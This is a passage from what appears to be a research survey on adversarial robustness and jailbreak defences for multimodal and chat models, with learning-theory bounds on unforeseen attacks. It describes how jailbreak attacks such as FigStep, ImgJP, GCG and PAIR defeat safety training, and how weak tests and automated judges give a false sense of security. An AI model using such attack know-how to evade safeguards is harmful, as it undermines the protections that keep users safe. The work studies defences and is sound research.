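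VLGuard, a defence that trains on harmful images and questions paired with refusals, has the opposite strengths. On the two LLaVA models, it cut FigStep's average success rate from 43% to 1% and MM-SafetyBench's from 25% to zero. ImgJP's success rate fell only from 67% to 62%, and GCG's from 63% to 52.5%. Training on examples of natural attacks and training on optimised noise protect against different attacks, as with paraphrases and embedding noise in *MixAT*.

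It is less clear why SafeMLLM works so well against readable text, which never appears in its harmful training examples. Some models may resist it partly because they become worse at reading. One 7-billion-parameter model's reading score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, fell from 22.6 to 13.5. But the LLaVA models' reading scores didn't fall, and FigStep's success rate on them still dropped from 40% and 46% to zero.

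Another possible explanation is that the models became more likely to refuse in general. Without the training on ordinary image questions, they refused many harmless ones, and one model's usefulness score fell from 7.34 to 1.97 out of 10. With that training, the total MM-Vet scores of all six models stayed within a point of the originals or improved, which is good evidence that they remained useful for ordinary questions. A stricter check would test whether the models also refuse harmless questions written in images.

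Yin and colleagues acknowledge that attacks through audio and video may still succeed. Their six attacks also don't include automated rewording of typed requests, the kind of attack PAIR uses and CAT was weak against, or noise optimised in an image and in text at the same time.

### Why a fixed encoder was enough for refusals but not for captions

SafeMLLM keeps an ordinary vision encoder and reports almost complete protection, whereas Malik and colleagues found that adversarial training with an ordinary encoder fails. The tasks differ in what the language model must extract from the image, which may explain the apparent conflict.

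Captioning a picture requires information about what is in it. If noise has replaced the features of a tennis player with those of something else, the language model has little information left to produce the right caption. Training it to produce that caption anyway teaches it to rely less on the image, which would explain why its captions of clean images also became worse.

To refuse a harmful request, the model only has to recognise it. In the two image-noise attacks, the request is typed in plain text, and the model can learn to refuse it regardless of what the image vectors contain. In the attacks with readable text, the request is in the image, but no computed noise stops the encoder from passing it on. SafeMLLM would face a harder test if an attacker wrote the request in an image and also added noise to keep the safety-trained model from recognising it. The language model might then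 receive misleading image features and no typed request.

### Training on both modalities at once

SafeMLLM trains with perturbed embeddings in both the image and text positions, and both sets contribute to its protection. Yin and colleagues removed each set in turn and ran ImgJP, the image attack, on three 13-billion-parameter models. The attack succeeded on 5%, 23% and 1% of requests without the embeddings before the request, where the image goes, and on 2%, 1% and 0% without those after it. Protection against image noise therefore depended mostly on training with noise in the image position.

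They also tried a more literal form of joint training, optimising a real image together with the embeddings after the request. This was not clearly more effective. On the smaller LLaVA model, ImgJP succeeded 5% of the time with joint training and 6% with SafeMLLM. On the larger model, it never succeeded with either method. But each training iteration on the larger model took 264 seconds instead of 39, because each attack step had to process 576 image vectors instead of eight embeddings.

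CLIP itself allows a cleaner test of separate training because it has separate encoders for images and text, so developers can make either one robust without changing the other. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) did this for the text encoder in *Robustness in Both Domains*, using a method called LEAF. For each caption, LEAF tries 50 random positions and then 50 random characters to find a single-character change that moves the embedding a long way. It then trains the encoder to give the altered caption the embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. This is FARE's objective applied to text, with the number of edited characters as the budget.

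The table shows the accuracy of one CLIP model under attack. The image attack has a budget of 2/255 and the text attack changes one character. The text task is to sort news articles by topic.

| Robust encoders | Images, attacked | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0% | 44.7% |
| Image only (FARE) | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Text only (LEAF) | 0.0% | 60.1% |
| Both | 46.0% | 63.2% |

A robust encoder in one modality gave no protection in the other, which is unsurprising because each test attacked an encoder that training in the other modality had not changed. Combining the two robust encoders kept nearly all the benefit of each. The combination also helps in tasks that use both modalities, such as searching for images with a typed query. After two character changes to the query, the original model ranked the right image first 30.7% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the model with both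 robust encoders.

Training against attacks in one modality can harm performance in another, even when it doesn't protect it. Because CLIP matches pictures to encoded class names, changes to the text encoder also affect image recognition. In an early version of LEAF, the training edits could turn one English word into another, and the encoder learned to treat the two as similar. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues largely avoided this loss by ruling out edits that create new English words. They trained the two encoders separately, and warn that an attacker who optimises changes to the image and text together might still succeed.

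### When protection should carry over

Speech is a useful case to reason about, because a spoken request can have exactly the same content as a typed one. Suppose a model turns both versions into representations that are at most a distance d apart. Suppose also that the probability of a harmful answer changes by at most K for each unit of distance. Then

risk of the spoken request ≤ risk of the typed request + K × d

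If the typed request succeeds 2% of the time, K is 0.5, and d is 0.04, then the spoken request can succeed at most 4% of the time. If d is 1, the limit rises to 52%, and if d is above 1.96, the limit exceeds 100% and gives no information. Safety training on text therefore limits the risk from speech when the two representations are very close.

The same inequality holds with speech and text exchanged, so weaknesses also carry over when the representations are close. If a reworded request succeeds 60% of the time when typed, then with the same K and d it must succeed between 58% and 62% of the time when spoken.

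An attacker can also add noise to the recording. If the noise moves the representation by up to a further distance e, the limit becomes the typed risk plus K × (d + e). With e = 0.6, it rises from 4% to 34%. Matching clean speech to text does not reduce e, which depends on how robust the audio encoder is. CAT and SafeMLLM train the language model on noisy embeddings, which can be seen as an attempt to reduce K instead. K is hard to measure for a large model, and adversarial examples suggest that it may be very large, so the inequality is more useful for identifying what protection depends on than for certifying a particular system.

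Protection should carry over when the defence trains the part of the model that all modalities share and the encoder still provides enough information for the right response. Refusing a typed request that accompanies a noisy image meets both conditions, but describing the image correctly doesn't, so the vision encoder needs its own adversarial training. For readable text in images, SafeMLLM's results are encouraging but CAT's are much weaker, so developers can't assume that training against embedding noise alone will protect the model.

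## Can all misleading inputs be listed, or enclosed in a larger bound?

A developer who learns that paraphrases or words in images mislead a model can add examples of them to the training data. Repeating this would eventually produce a safe model if somebody could list every kind of misleading input. The alternative is to widen the norm ball until it includes the unlisted inputs.

### The size of the input space

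There are too many possible inputs to check one at a time. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000^20, or about 10^102, strings of 20 tokens. A billion computers, each testing a billion strings a second since the Big Bang, would have tested fewer than 10^36.

In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk on finding failures in language models, Casper (2024) concludes that developers can never make a model safe by going through its inputs. Red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, have to search selectively, so developers find some failures and don't foresee others. Casper's example is Cygnet, a chat model that its developer had made unusually robust. Within about a day of its release, red teams got dangerous instructions from it with simple prompts.

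However, the size of the space alone does not show that a defence is impossible. Chat models regularly give sensible answers to strings that nobody has tested, because they generalise from their training data. Some guarantees also cover even larger sets. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around one CIFAR-10 image contains up to 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, images, since each of the 3,072 values can take 17 levels. Interval bound propagation can certify all of them in one calculation, because it uses a simple description of the ball instead of a list of images.

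No list or bound can describe exactly which inputs are misleading. An input misleads a model when the model's answer differs from the right one, so describing all such inputs would require a way to find the right answer to every input, which is the task the model itself has to learn. Defenders therefore rely on features that past attacks shared. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines filters that inspect or alter a request before a chat model answers it. One filter looks for improbable text. Others assume that the attacker has added a single block of text, or that the attack stops working when a few characters change. These assumptions fit GCG strings well, but a semantic attack in fluent English satisfies none of them.

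A list of attack classes is much shorter than a list of strings, and adding a class can help a great deal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that training on past-tense requests easily fixed models' vulnerability to them, but they had to discover the vulnerability first. Nobody can tell how many classes are still missing, so Casper gives researchers two aims, to shrink this gap and to estimate its size.

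### What real attackers can submit

One way to avoid listing attacks is to state what the attacker needs to achieve. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguished five sets of rules for attackers and looked for a real situation that fits each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version that people can't tell from a given original | None found |
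| Any version that keeps the original's content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks ordinary | Wearing a disguise past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything with the required content | Sending spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Small norm balls come closest to the first row, the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example. Someone streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Attackers also prefer easy methods, and knocking over a stop sign takes less effort than computing a subtle pattern to put on it.

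Gilmer and colleagues then tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Their attack changed only the background, so the digit stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts and without access to the network's weights. The background changes were so large that a norm ball wide enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

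An attacker who can submit anything may not need to alter an input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard, which is right on 93.6% of clean images, would fail after about 16 images on average. The best ordinary model, which is right on 99.5%, would fail after about 200. Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, dissented in a passage he added to it, arguing that the number of errors usually matters less than how easily attackers can find and repeat them, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, an adversarially trained model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

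*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no perturbation set. An attacker could submit any image that human judges unanimously considered an obvious bird or bicycle. The model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain, and one confident mistake would defeat it. To prevent it from always abstaining, it also had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs correctly. The main prize would go to the first defence to survive 90 days of attacks by people with full access to its code and weights.

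In this contest, human judgement replaces the list. The rules cover every clear image, including kinds nobody has thought of. However, people have to look at each attack, and the method suits only tasks on which people agree. If a model survived for 90 days, that would show only that the attackers had failed so far. Letting models abstain on anything unfamiliar makes the goal more realistic, but a chat model that did the same would refuse many harmless requests.

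### Why a wider ball creates new errors

Engineers often design a building to hold several times its maximum expected load. Casper recommends a similar safety margin for AI, applied to a model's internal numbers. The simplest equivalent for inputs would be to train on a much larger norm ball. This would be safe if no change inside the ball affected the right answer.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, distinguished two ways in which a model can respond wrongly to a change:

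- In a sensitivity error, the right answer stays the same but the model's answer changes.
- In an invariance error, the right answer changes but the model's answer stays the same.

A classifier that labels every picture a cat never makes a sensitivity error, but it makes an invariance error whenever someone changes a picture of a cat into a picture of something else.

Jacobsen and colleagues also built a task in which one flaw causes both errors. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres with a common centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere a point is on. It calculates the point's distance from the centre without using ten of the coordinates, yet it classifies nearly 100% of random points correctly. An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere, shifting some of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier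 mistakes it for an inner point. The attacker can also move an inner point along the ignored coordinates to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer. Testing only for sensitivity errors would reveal nothing wrong on the inner sphere.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a goldfinch and two altered versions, both at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original. One version adds faint random noise, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. Any ℓ2 ball centred on the original that includes the first version also includes the second, so adversarial training on that ball would teach the model to call a pineapple a goldfinch.

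Training against a norm ball can't prevent both sensitivity errors and invariance errors, whatever the ball's radius. Let ε* be the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different right answer. Because norms don't match meaning exactly, some inputs farther away than ε* still have the original answer. A ball of radius ε* or less leaves those inputs out, so the model may make sensitivity errors on them. A larger ball contains inputs with a different right answer, and a model that never changes its answer within the ball makes invariance errors on those.

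A better measure of distance would reduce the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect distance would place every input closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. Anyone with such a distance and one labelled example of each class could classify every new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier could be used to define a perfect distance, for instance 1 between different inputs in the same class and 2 between inputs in different classes.

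### The MNIST experiment

Tramèr and colleagues measured invariance errors on MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. For each test digit, their program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to look more like it, within a fixed limit. The program made 100 altered digits for each type of attack, and one of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

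With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the program changed people's answers for 21% of the digits under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and 37% under a budget of 0.4. Hand editing changed them for 26% and 88% under the same budgets. Changing a few pixels by any amount worked for 55% of the digits, and the successful cases changed about 26 pixels on average.

The table shows how often each model's answer matched people's new answer on the digits the program successfully altered. Binary-ABS is a defence that ignores most small changes in brightness.

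| Alteration | Undefended | Trained on ℓ∞ noise of 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The second row is probably based on only 21 images, but the defended networks did worse in every row. Binary-ABS had a measured accuracy of 60% under ordinary attacks with a budget of 0.4. Jacobsen and colleagues explain how such robustness can mislead, using the example of a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white. The rounding removes most small changes, but it can also remove the difference between a 1 and a 4.

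One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the 100 digits the program had altered within that bound, and on 12% of the hand-edited ones. These figures match the shares of images that people still gave their original label, as expected of a network that almost never changes its answer. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label stays right for every perturbation within the bound.

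Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of budgets up to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's labels, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. This side effect extended beyond the training budget, although the robustness does not. A network trained at 0.2 made more invariance errors than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

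Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the standard dataset, MNIST, contains features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and noise of 0.4 hardly affects it, but a person wouldn't identify an 8 that way. Rotating and shifting the training images made the networks agree with people more often, though networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

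How much this conflict matters elsewhere depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10, it is fairly small at the usual 8/255 but grows as the budget increases. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their labels. In 39% of these invalid images, most people saw the same wrong class as the network. Removing the invalid images raised the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Changes of 25/255 can fool people reliably, and some researchers have trained at 32/255.

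### Synonyms and antonyms

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) found a similar conflict in text. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A synonym attack replaces words without changing the right answer, and succeeds if the model's answer changes. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite, and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. These are the results for RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT.

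| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial synonym swaps (A2T) | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made the model worse at noticing antonyms. The balanced method trains the model to represent a sentence similarly to its synonym versions and differently from its antonym versions. It nearly halved the success of antonym attacks but lost most of the protection against synonym attacks. A2T reduced synonym attacks by about a third with almost no increase in antonym attacks, so the trade-off is less severe for some methods than for others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some synonym swaps do change the meaning and some antonym swaps don't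 change the right answer.

Chat models can make the same two errors. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance", in which new wording changes the model's response even though the harmful intent stays the same. Over-refusal can be the opposite error, in which a model treats a harmless request like a harmful one it resembles. Training a model to ignore wording therefore helps only if it still responds to the words that make a request harmless.

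### Test suites are lists too

A developer who can't list every attack for training can't list every attack for testing either. The consistency-training experiment, for example, used 100 harmful requests for training and a different 100 for testing, but wrapped both sets in the same jailbreak format. The test therefore measures generalisation to new requests but provides little evidence about new kinds of attack.

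Benchmarks such as ImageNet-UA improve on this by reserving whole classes of attack for testing. But once a benchmark is public, developers can adjust their methods until they do well on it, even if they never train on its attacks. Brown and colleagues planned a contest with a warm-up round of three fixed attacks, and expected many entries to resist those three but fail against others. In the main contest, each new defence had to withstand every image that attackers had already submitted, and then faced new attacks designed against it.

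Such adaptive attacks produce very different results from fixed tests. They broke all twelve language-model defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. An adaptive test is still incomplete, because it covers only what particular attackers thought of and had time to try. A defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one successful method (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*).

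### Gradient masking

A defence can also pass a test by making misleading inputs harder to find without removing them. Gradient masking did this for Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network by leaving PGD without a gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues identified three design features that cause masking. Some defences use operations, such as rounding, that have no useful gradient. Others add randomness, so the gradient varies from one run to the next. Others involve very long computations, in which the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

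Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. For example, an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, and an attacker who can see the gradient should do at least as well as one who can't. If either expectation fails, the test attack is probably too weak. Other researchers then began to treat defences with none of these signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the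 signs don't identify every case, so this checklist is incomplete as well. Masking can even arise during adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found it in some training runs but not in others with the same settings.

A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" shows how far a measured score can fall. It adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. Each attack listed after PGD builds on the one above it.

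| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Computed on a version that simply averages the predictions | 32.6% |
| Averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

All of these techniques already existed. Before building their attack, the researchers checked the original test by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was sure to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak.

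A bug in the first version of the evaluators' attack allowed changes larger than the budget, which made the defence look even weaker than it was. One of the defence's designers found the bug. The corrected study saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program.

### Errors by automated judges

Tests of chat models have a further source of error. A program can easily check whether a classifier chose the right label, but deciding whether a long answer is harmful takes judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with 6,642 human labels. The answers came from four open models under direct requests and several kinds of attack, and one automated judge had already flagged every answer as harmful.

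People rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. (The paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages, but its other figures fit the counts.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. They were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong, so a majority vote doesn't solve the problem.

The study left out every answer that the first judge labelled safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to classify, so these figures don't mean that judges are no better than chance across all answers. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

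A judge's errors matter most when an attack makes many attempts, because one flagged answer usually counts as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

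Evaluators can make the results more reliable by checking several flagged answers for each request, or by choosing requests on which judges tend to be accurate. Average accuracy rose to 70% with the 41 best requests out of 100. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't merely fooled the scoring system. The judge study included no adversarially trained models, whose answers may differ in style from those of ordinary models, so the size of the error in published success rates for methods such as CAT and DAT is unknown.

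## What can be proved about attacks that were not known in training?

A proof, unlike a test, covers every attack that satisfies its assumptions, including ones nobody has thought of. Its value therefore depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

### When the learner knows the perturbation set

In learning theory, a model's class is the set of classifiers that training could produce. The VC dimension of a class, d, measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For classifiers that label every number above some cut-off "yes" and the rest "no", d is 1, because no cut-off gives "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no" for the larger. For classifiers that label numbers "yes" only inside an interval, d is 2. If the class contains a perfect classifier, ordinary learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d divided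 by the acceptable error rate.

Robust learning against a known perturbation set needs at most a constant factor more examples than this. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, and Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved this independently for every perturbation set. Both methods train many classifiers adversarially on random parts of the data and combine their votes. A single adversarially trained classifier can fail no matter how much data it has, even when d is 1.

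The voting can take a lot of computation. Montasser proved that some classes need at least d* separate runs of adversarial training, where d*, the dual VC dimension, can be as high as 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 10, that is 2,047 runs. Each run must also find the exact worst case, which PGD can't guarantee.

### Learning from an attacker

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied a learner that doesn't know the perturbation set but can send classifiers to an attack program. A perfect attacker receives a classifier and a labelled example. It either returns a permitted change that fools the classifier or certifies that none exists. The simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, works as follows:

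1. The learner sends its current classifier to the attacker with each training example in turn.
2. When the attacker returns a misclassified version, the learner adds it to its data with the right label and updates the classifier.
3. The learner stops once the attacker has certified the same classifier on every training example.

The number of updates depends on the class's Littlestone dimension (Lit). This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the learner sees inputs one at a time and gets the right label after each answer. Each misclassified version the attacker returns is one such mistake, so this learner makes at most Lit updates.

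Suppose there are 1,024 possible cut-offs and the learner always guesses the middle of those that remain. Each mistake rules out at least half of them, so after ten mistakes only one remains, and Lit is 10. With 1,000 training examples, the learner needs at most eleven passes through the data, or 11,000 queries.

Montasser and colleagues also prove that the result holds on new examples. To keep the error under attack below ε with probability 1 − δ, CycleRobust needs a number of examples proportional to

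(Lit + log(1/δ)) / ε

and at most about Lit queries for each example. A more complicated algorithm needs a number of examples that depends only on d and d*, but its number of queries grows exponentially with them. Montasser's voting method reduces this growth to a polynomial in d and d*, multiplied by Lit.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on Lit altogether. With n possible cut-offs, the number of queries the learner needs grows with log n, even if it knows the exact distribution of ordinary inputs. If there are infinitely many cut-offs, no fixed number of queries is always enough, even though d is still 1.

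In this setting, the attacker knows the perturbation set but the learner does not. Somebody has to program that set into the attacker, and Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect attacker is generally intractable even for simple sets. The guarantee covers only attacks within the programmed set.

**Imperfect attackers.** The learner can also use an imperfect attack program such as PGD, by keeping a classifier that withstands a long enough run of attacks. Suppose Lit is 10 and the goal is for this attacker to succeed less than 5% of the time. A classifier that this attacker fools at least 5% of the time has at most a 0.05% chance of withstanding 150 attacks in a row. The learner tries at most eleven classifiers, so the chance of keeping a bad one is at most about 0.5%, and the process takes at most 1,650 attacks.

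This guarantee covers only future attacks by the same program, which must not change over time. A classifier may withstand these attacks because its errors are rare or because the program is bad at finding them, and the learner can't tell which. Gradient masking, for example, makes PGD worse at finding errors. Montasser and colleagues accept this limitation, but point out that their method can use any new attack program to build a defence against that program.

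**Updating after deployment.** In the third setting, real attackers target a deployed classifier. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input, obtains the right label and updates. The total number of successful attacks is then at most Lit, even if the attackers change their methods. (Continual robust training is a practical method with a similar aim.)

However, the class must contain a classifier that resists all the attacks, and Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task shows that there may be none. The learner also has to notice every successful attack. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the halving argument only limits the number of successful attacks to 16 billion. To achieve even that limit, the learner would have to compare all the remaining settings after each attack.

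### Limiting how much features vary

Montasser and colleagues did not settle when robustness to one attacker carries over to another. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a sufficient condition for this. They split a model into a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns those numbers into an answer. The learner trains against a perturbation set S, and the real attacker uses a larger set T that contains S.

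The variation of h under T, written V(h, T), measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same input:

V(h, T) = average over inputs x of the largest ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, where x₁ and x₂ are both in T(x)

The bound is

loss under T ≤ loss under S + ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the final classifier's output changes with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss changes with that output.

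The derivation compares the worst version of an input in T with the worst version in S. Their losses differ by at most ρ times the distance between the model's outputs, and that distance is at most σ times the distance between their features. Both versions lie in T, so their features are no further apart than the largest feature distance between any two versions in T. Averaging over inputs gives the bound.

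The linear classifier from the earlier worked example, with weights 1, −2 and 1, gives the input (1, 0, 1) a score of 2. If the score is the only feature, and the loss is 1 minus the score when the score is below 1 and zero otherwise, then ρ and σ are both 1. When the training attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the worst score is 0.8 and the loss is 0.2. When the new attack has a budget of 0.5, the worst score is 0 and the loss is 1. The new attack can produce any score from 0 to 4, so the variation is 4 and the bound on the loss is 4.2.

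Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter bound. In place of the variation, it uses the greatest distance from any features the new attack can produce to the nearest features the training attack can produce. In the example, the training attack can produce scores from 0.8 to 3.2, so this distance is 0.8, which equals the difference between the two losses.

Low variation does not by itself make a model robust. Halving the classifier's weights halves the variation and reduces the difference between the losses to 0.4. But the loss under the new attack is still 1, because the loss under the training attack has risen to 0.6.

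### From the training attack to an unknown one

A learner that doesn't know T can't measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an "expansion function" s exists, such that

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor in the class, with s(x) approaching zero as x does. Reducing the variation under the training attack then also reduces the limit on variation under the new one.

They prove that such a function exists for some linear feature extractors when both attacks use norm-bounded noise. If both use the ℓ2 norm, with budgets ε₁ in training and ε₂ afterwards, one valid choice is

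s(x) = B × (ε₂/ε₁) × x

where B is the largest allowed ratio between the most and least that the extractor stretches any direction. This ratio matters because features could otherwise be nearly constant in the directions that the training attack uses and vary greatly in others. Similarly, if the training attack changed only an image's brightness, a feature that responded only to colour would have no variation in training but could vary widely under a colour attack.

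For neural networks, the evidence is empirical. Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 saved versions of their CIFAR-10 networks for each training norm, and drew the lowest straight line that stayed above all the points. The line's slope was 1.72 when the ℓ∞ budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. It was 16.12 when the set of attacks expanded from ℓ2 noise to include ℓ∞ noise as well, which gives a much weaker limit. These lines describe the networks and attacks that were measured and don't prove that a limit exists for others.

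### Training with variation regularisation

The theory suggests adding a penalty to adversarial training:

adversarial loss + λ × the largest ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ for two versions in the training set S(x)

PGD searches the training ball for two altered copies of each image whose features are as far apart as possible, and training then reduces the distance between those features. In the main experiments, the features are the network's final outputs.

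The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The training budgets are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. StAdv warps an image by shifting its pixels slightly. The last column also includes an attack that changes colours. In the columns for new attacks, the attacker may also use the training attack.

| Training | No attack | Training attack | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1 | StAdv | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
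| ℓ2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2 with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞ with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The penalty helped most against StAdv, which neither norm describes well. It didn't help the ℓ∞-trained network against larger ℓ2 noise, and it lowered that network's ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points. Even with the penalty, more than 87% of images were vulnerable to at least one attack. Results were similar across three random seeds. Gains on other datasets varied. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the penalty raised the share of images that an ℓ∞-trained network classified correctly under every attack from 25.7% to 31.8%.

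Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training, which limits changes by a learned measure of how different two images look. With that limit set to 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy against four kinds of attack together from 2.1% to 24.9%, but lowered accuracy against ℓ∞ noise alone from 38.8% to 31.4%. With the limit set to 1, it raised accuracy against the four together only from 27.8% to 28.8%. Dai and colleagues report the 28.8% as a record, but most of that robustness came from perceptual adversarial training itself.

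The bound itself is not very informative for these networks. Dai and colleagues used their fitted lines to predict an upper limit on the loss in twelve combinations of network and new attack. Giving all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability results in a loss of about 2.30, and ten of the twelve predicted limits were higher than that. The other two limits were 1.91 and 1.16, and the measured losses exceeded them, at 1.93 and 1.51. PGD may have missed the most distant pairs of images and so underestimated the variation. The experiments therefore support the penalty as a training method more than the bound as a guarantee.

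### Allowing the learner to abstain

The results so far apply to classifiers that must answer every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops this requirement and places no limit on what the attacker may submit. Its learner can abstain, and it sees the whole unlabelled test set before deciding which inputs to answer.

The learner needs both the ability to abstain and access to the test set. If the training data contain only one kind of input, they don't determine the right answers for very different inputs, so the learner must be able to abstain. But if it decides where to abstain before seeing the test set, an attacker can find one input that it accepts and misclassifies, then submit that input thousands of times. Seeing the test set first lets the learner detect the suspicious cluster these copies form.

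Suppose the right answer is "yes" inside an unknown interval, and the training data contain only "no" examples at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The interval must lie within a single gap, either between two neighbouring examples or beyond one of the ends. If the learner declines to answer on test inputs in any gap that contains more than five of them, and answers "no" on the rest, all its errors fall in that one gap, so it makes at most five.

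Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class with a finite VC dimension:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Find another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test set, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

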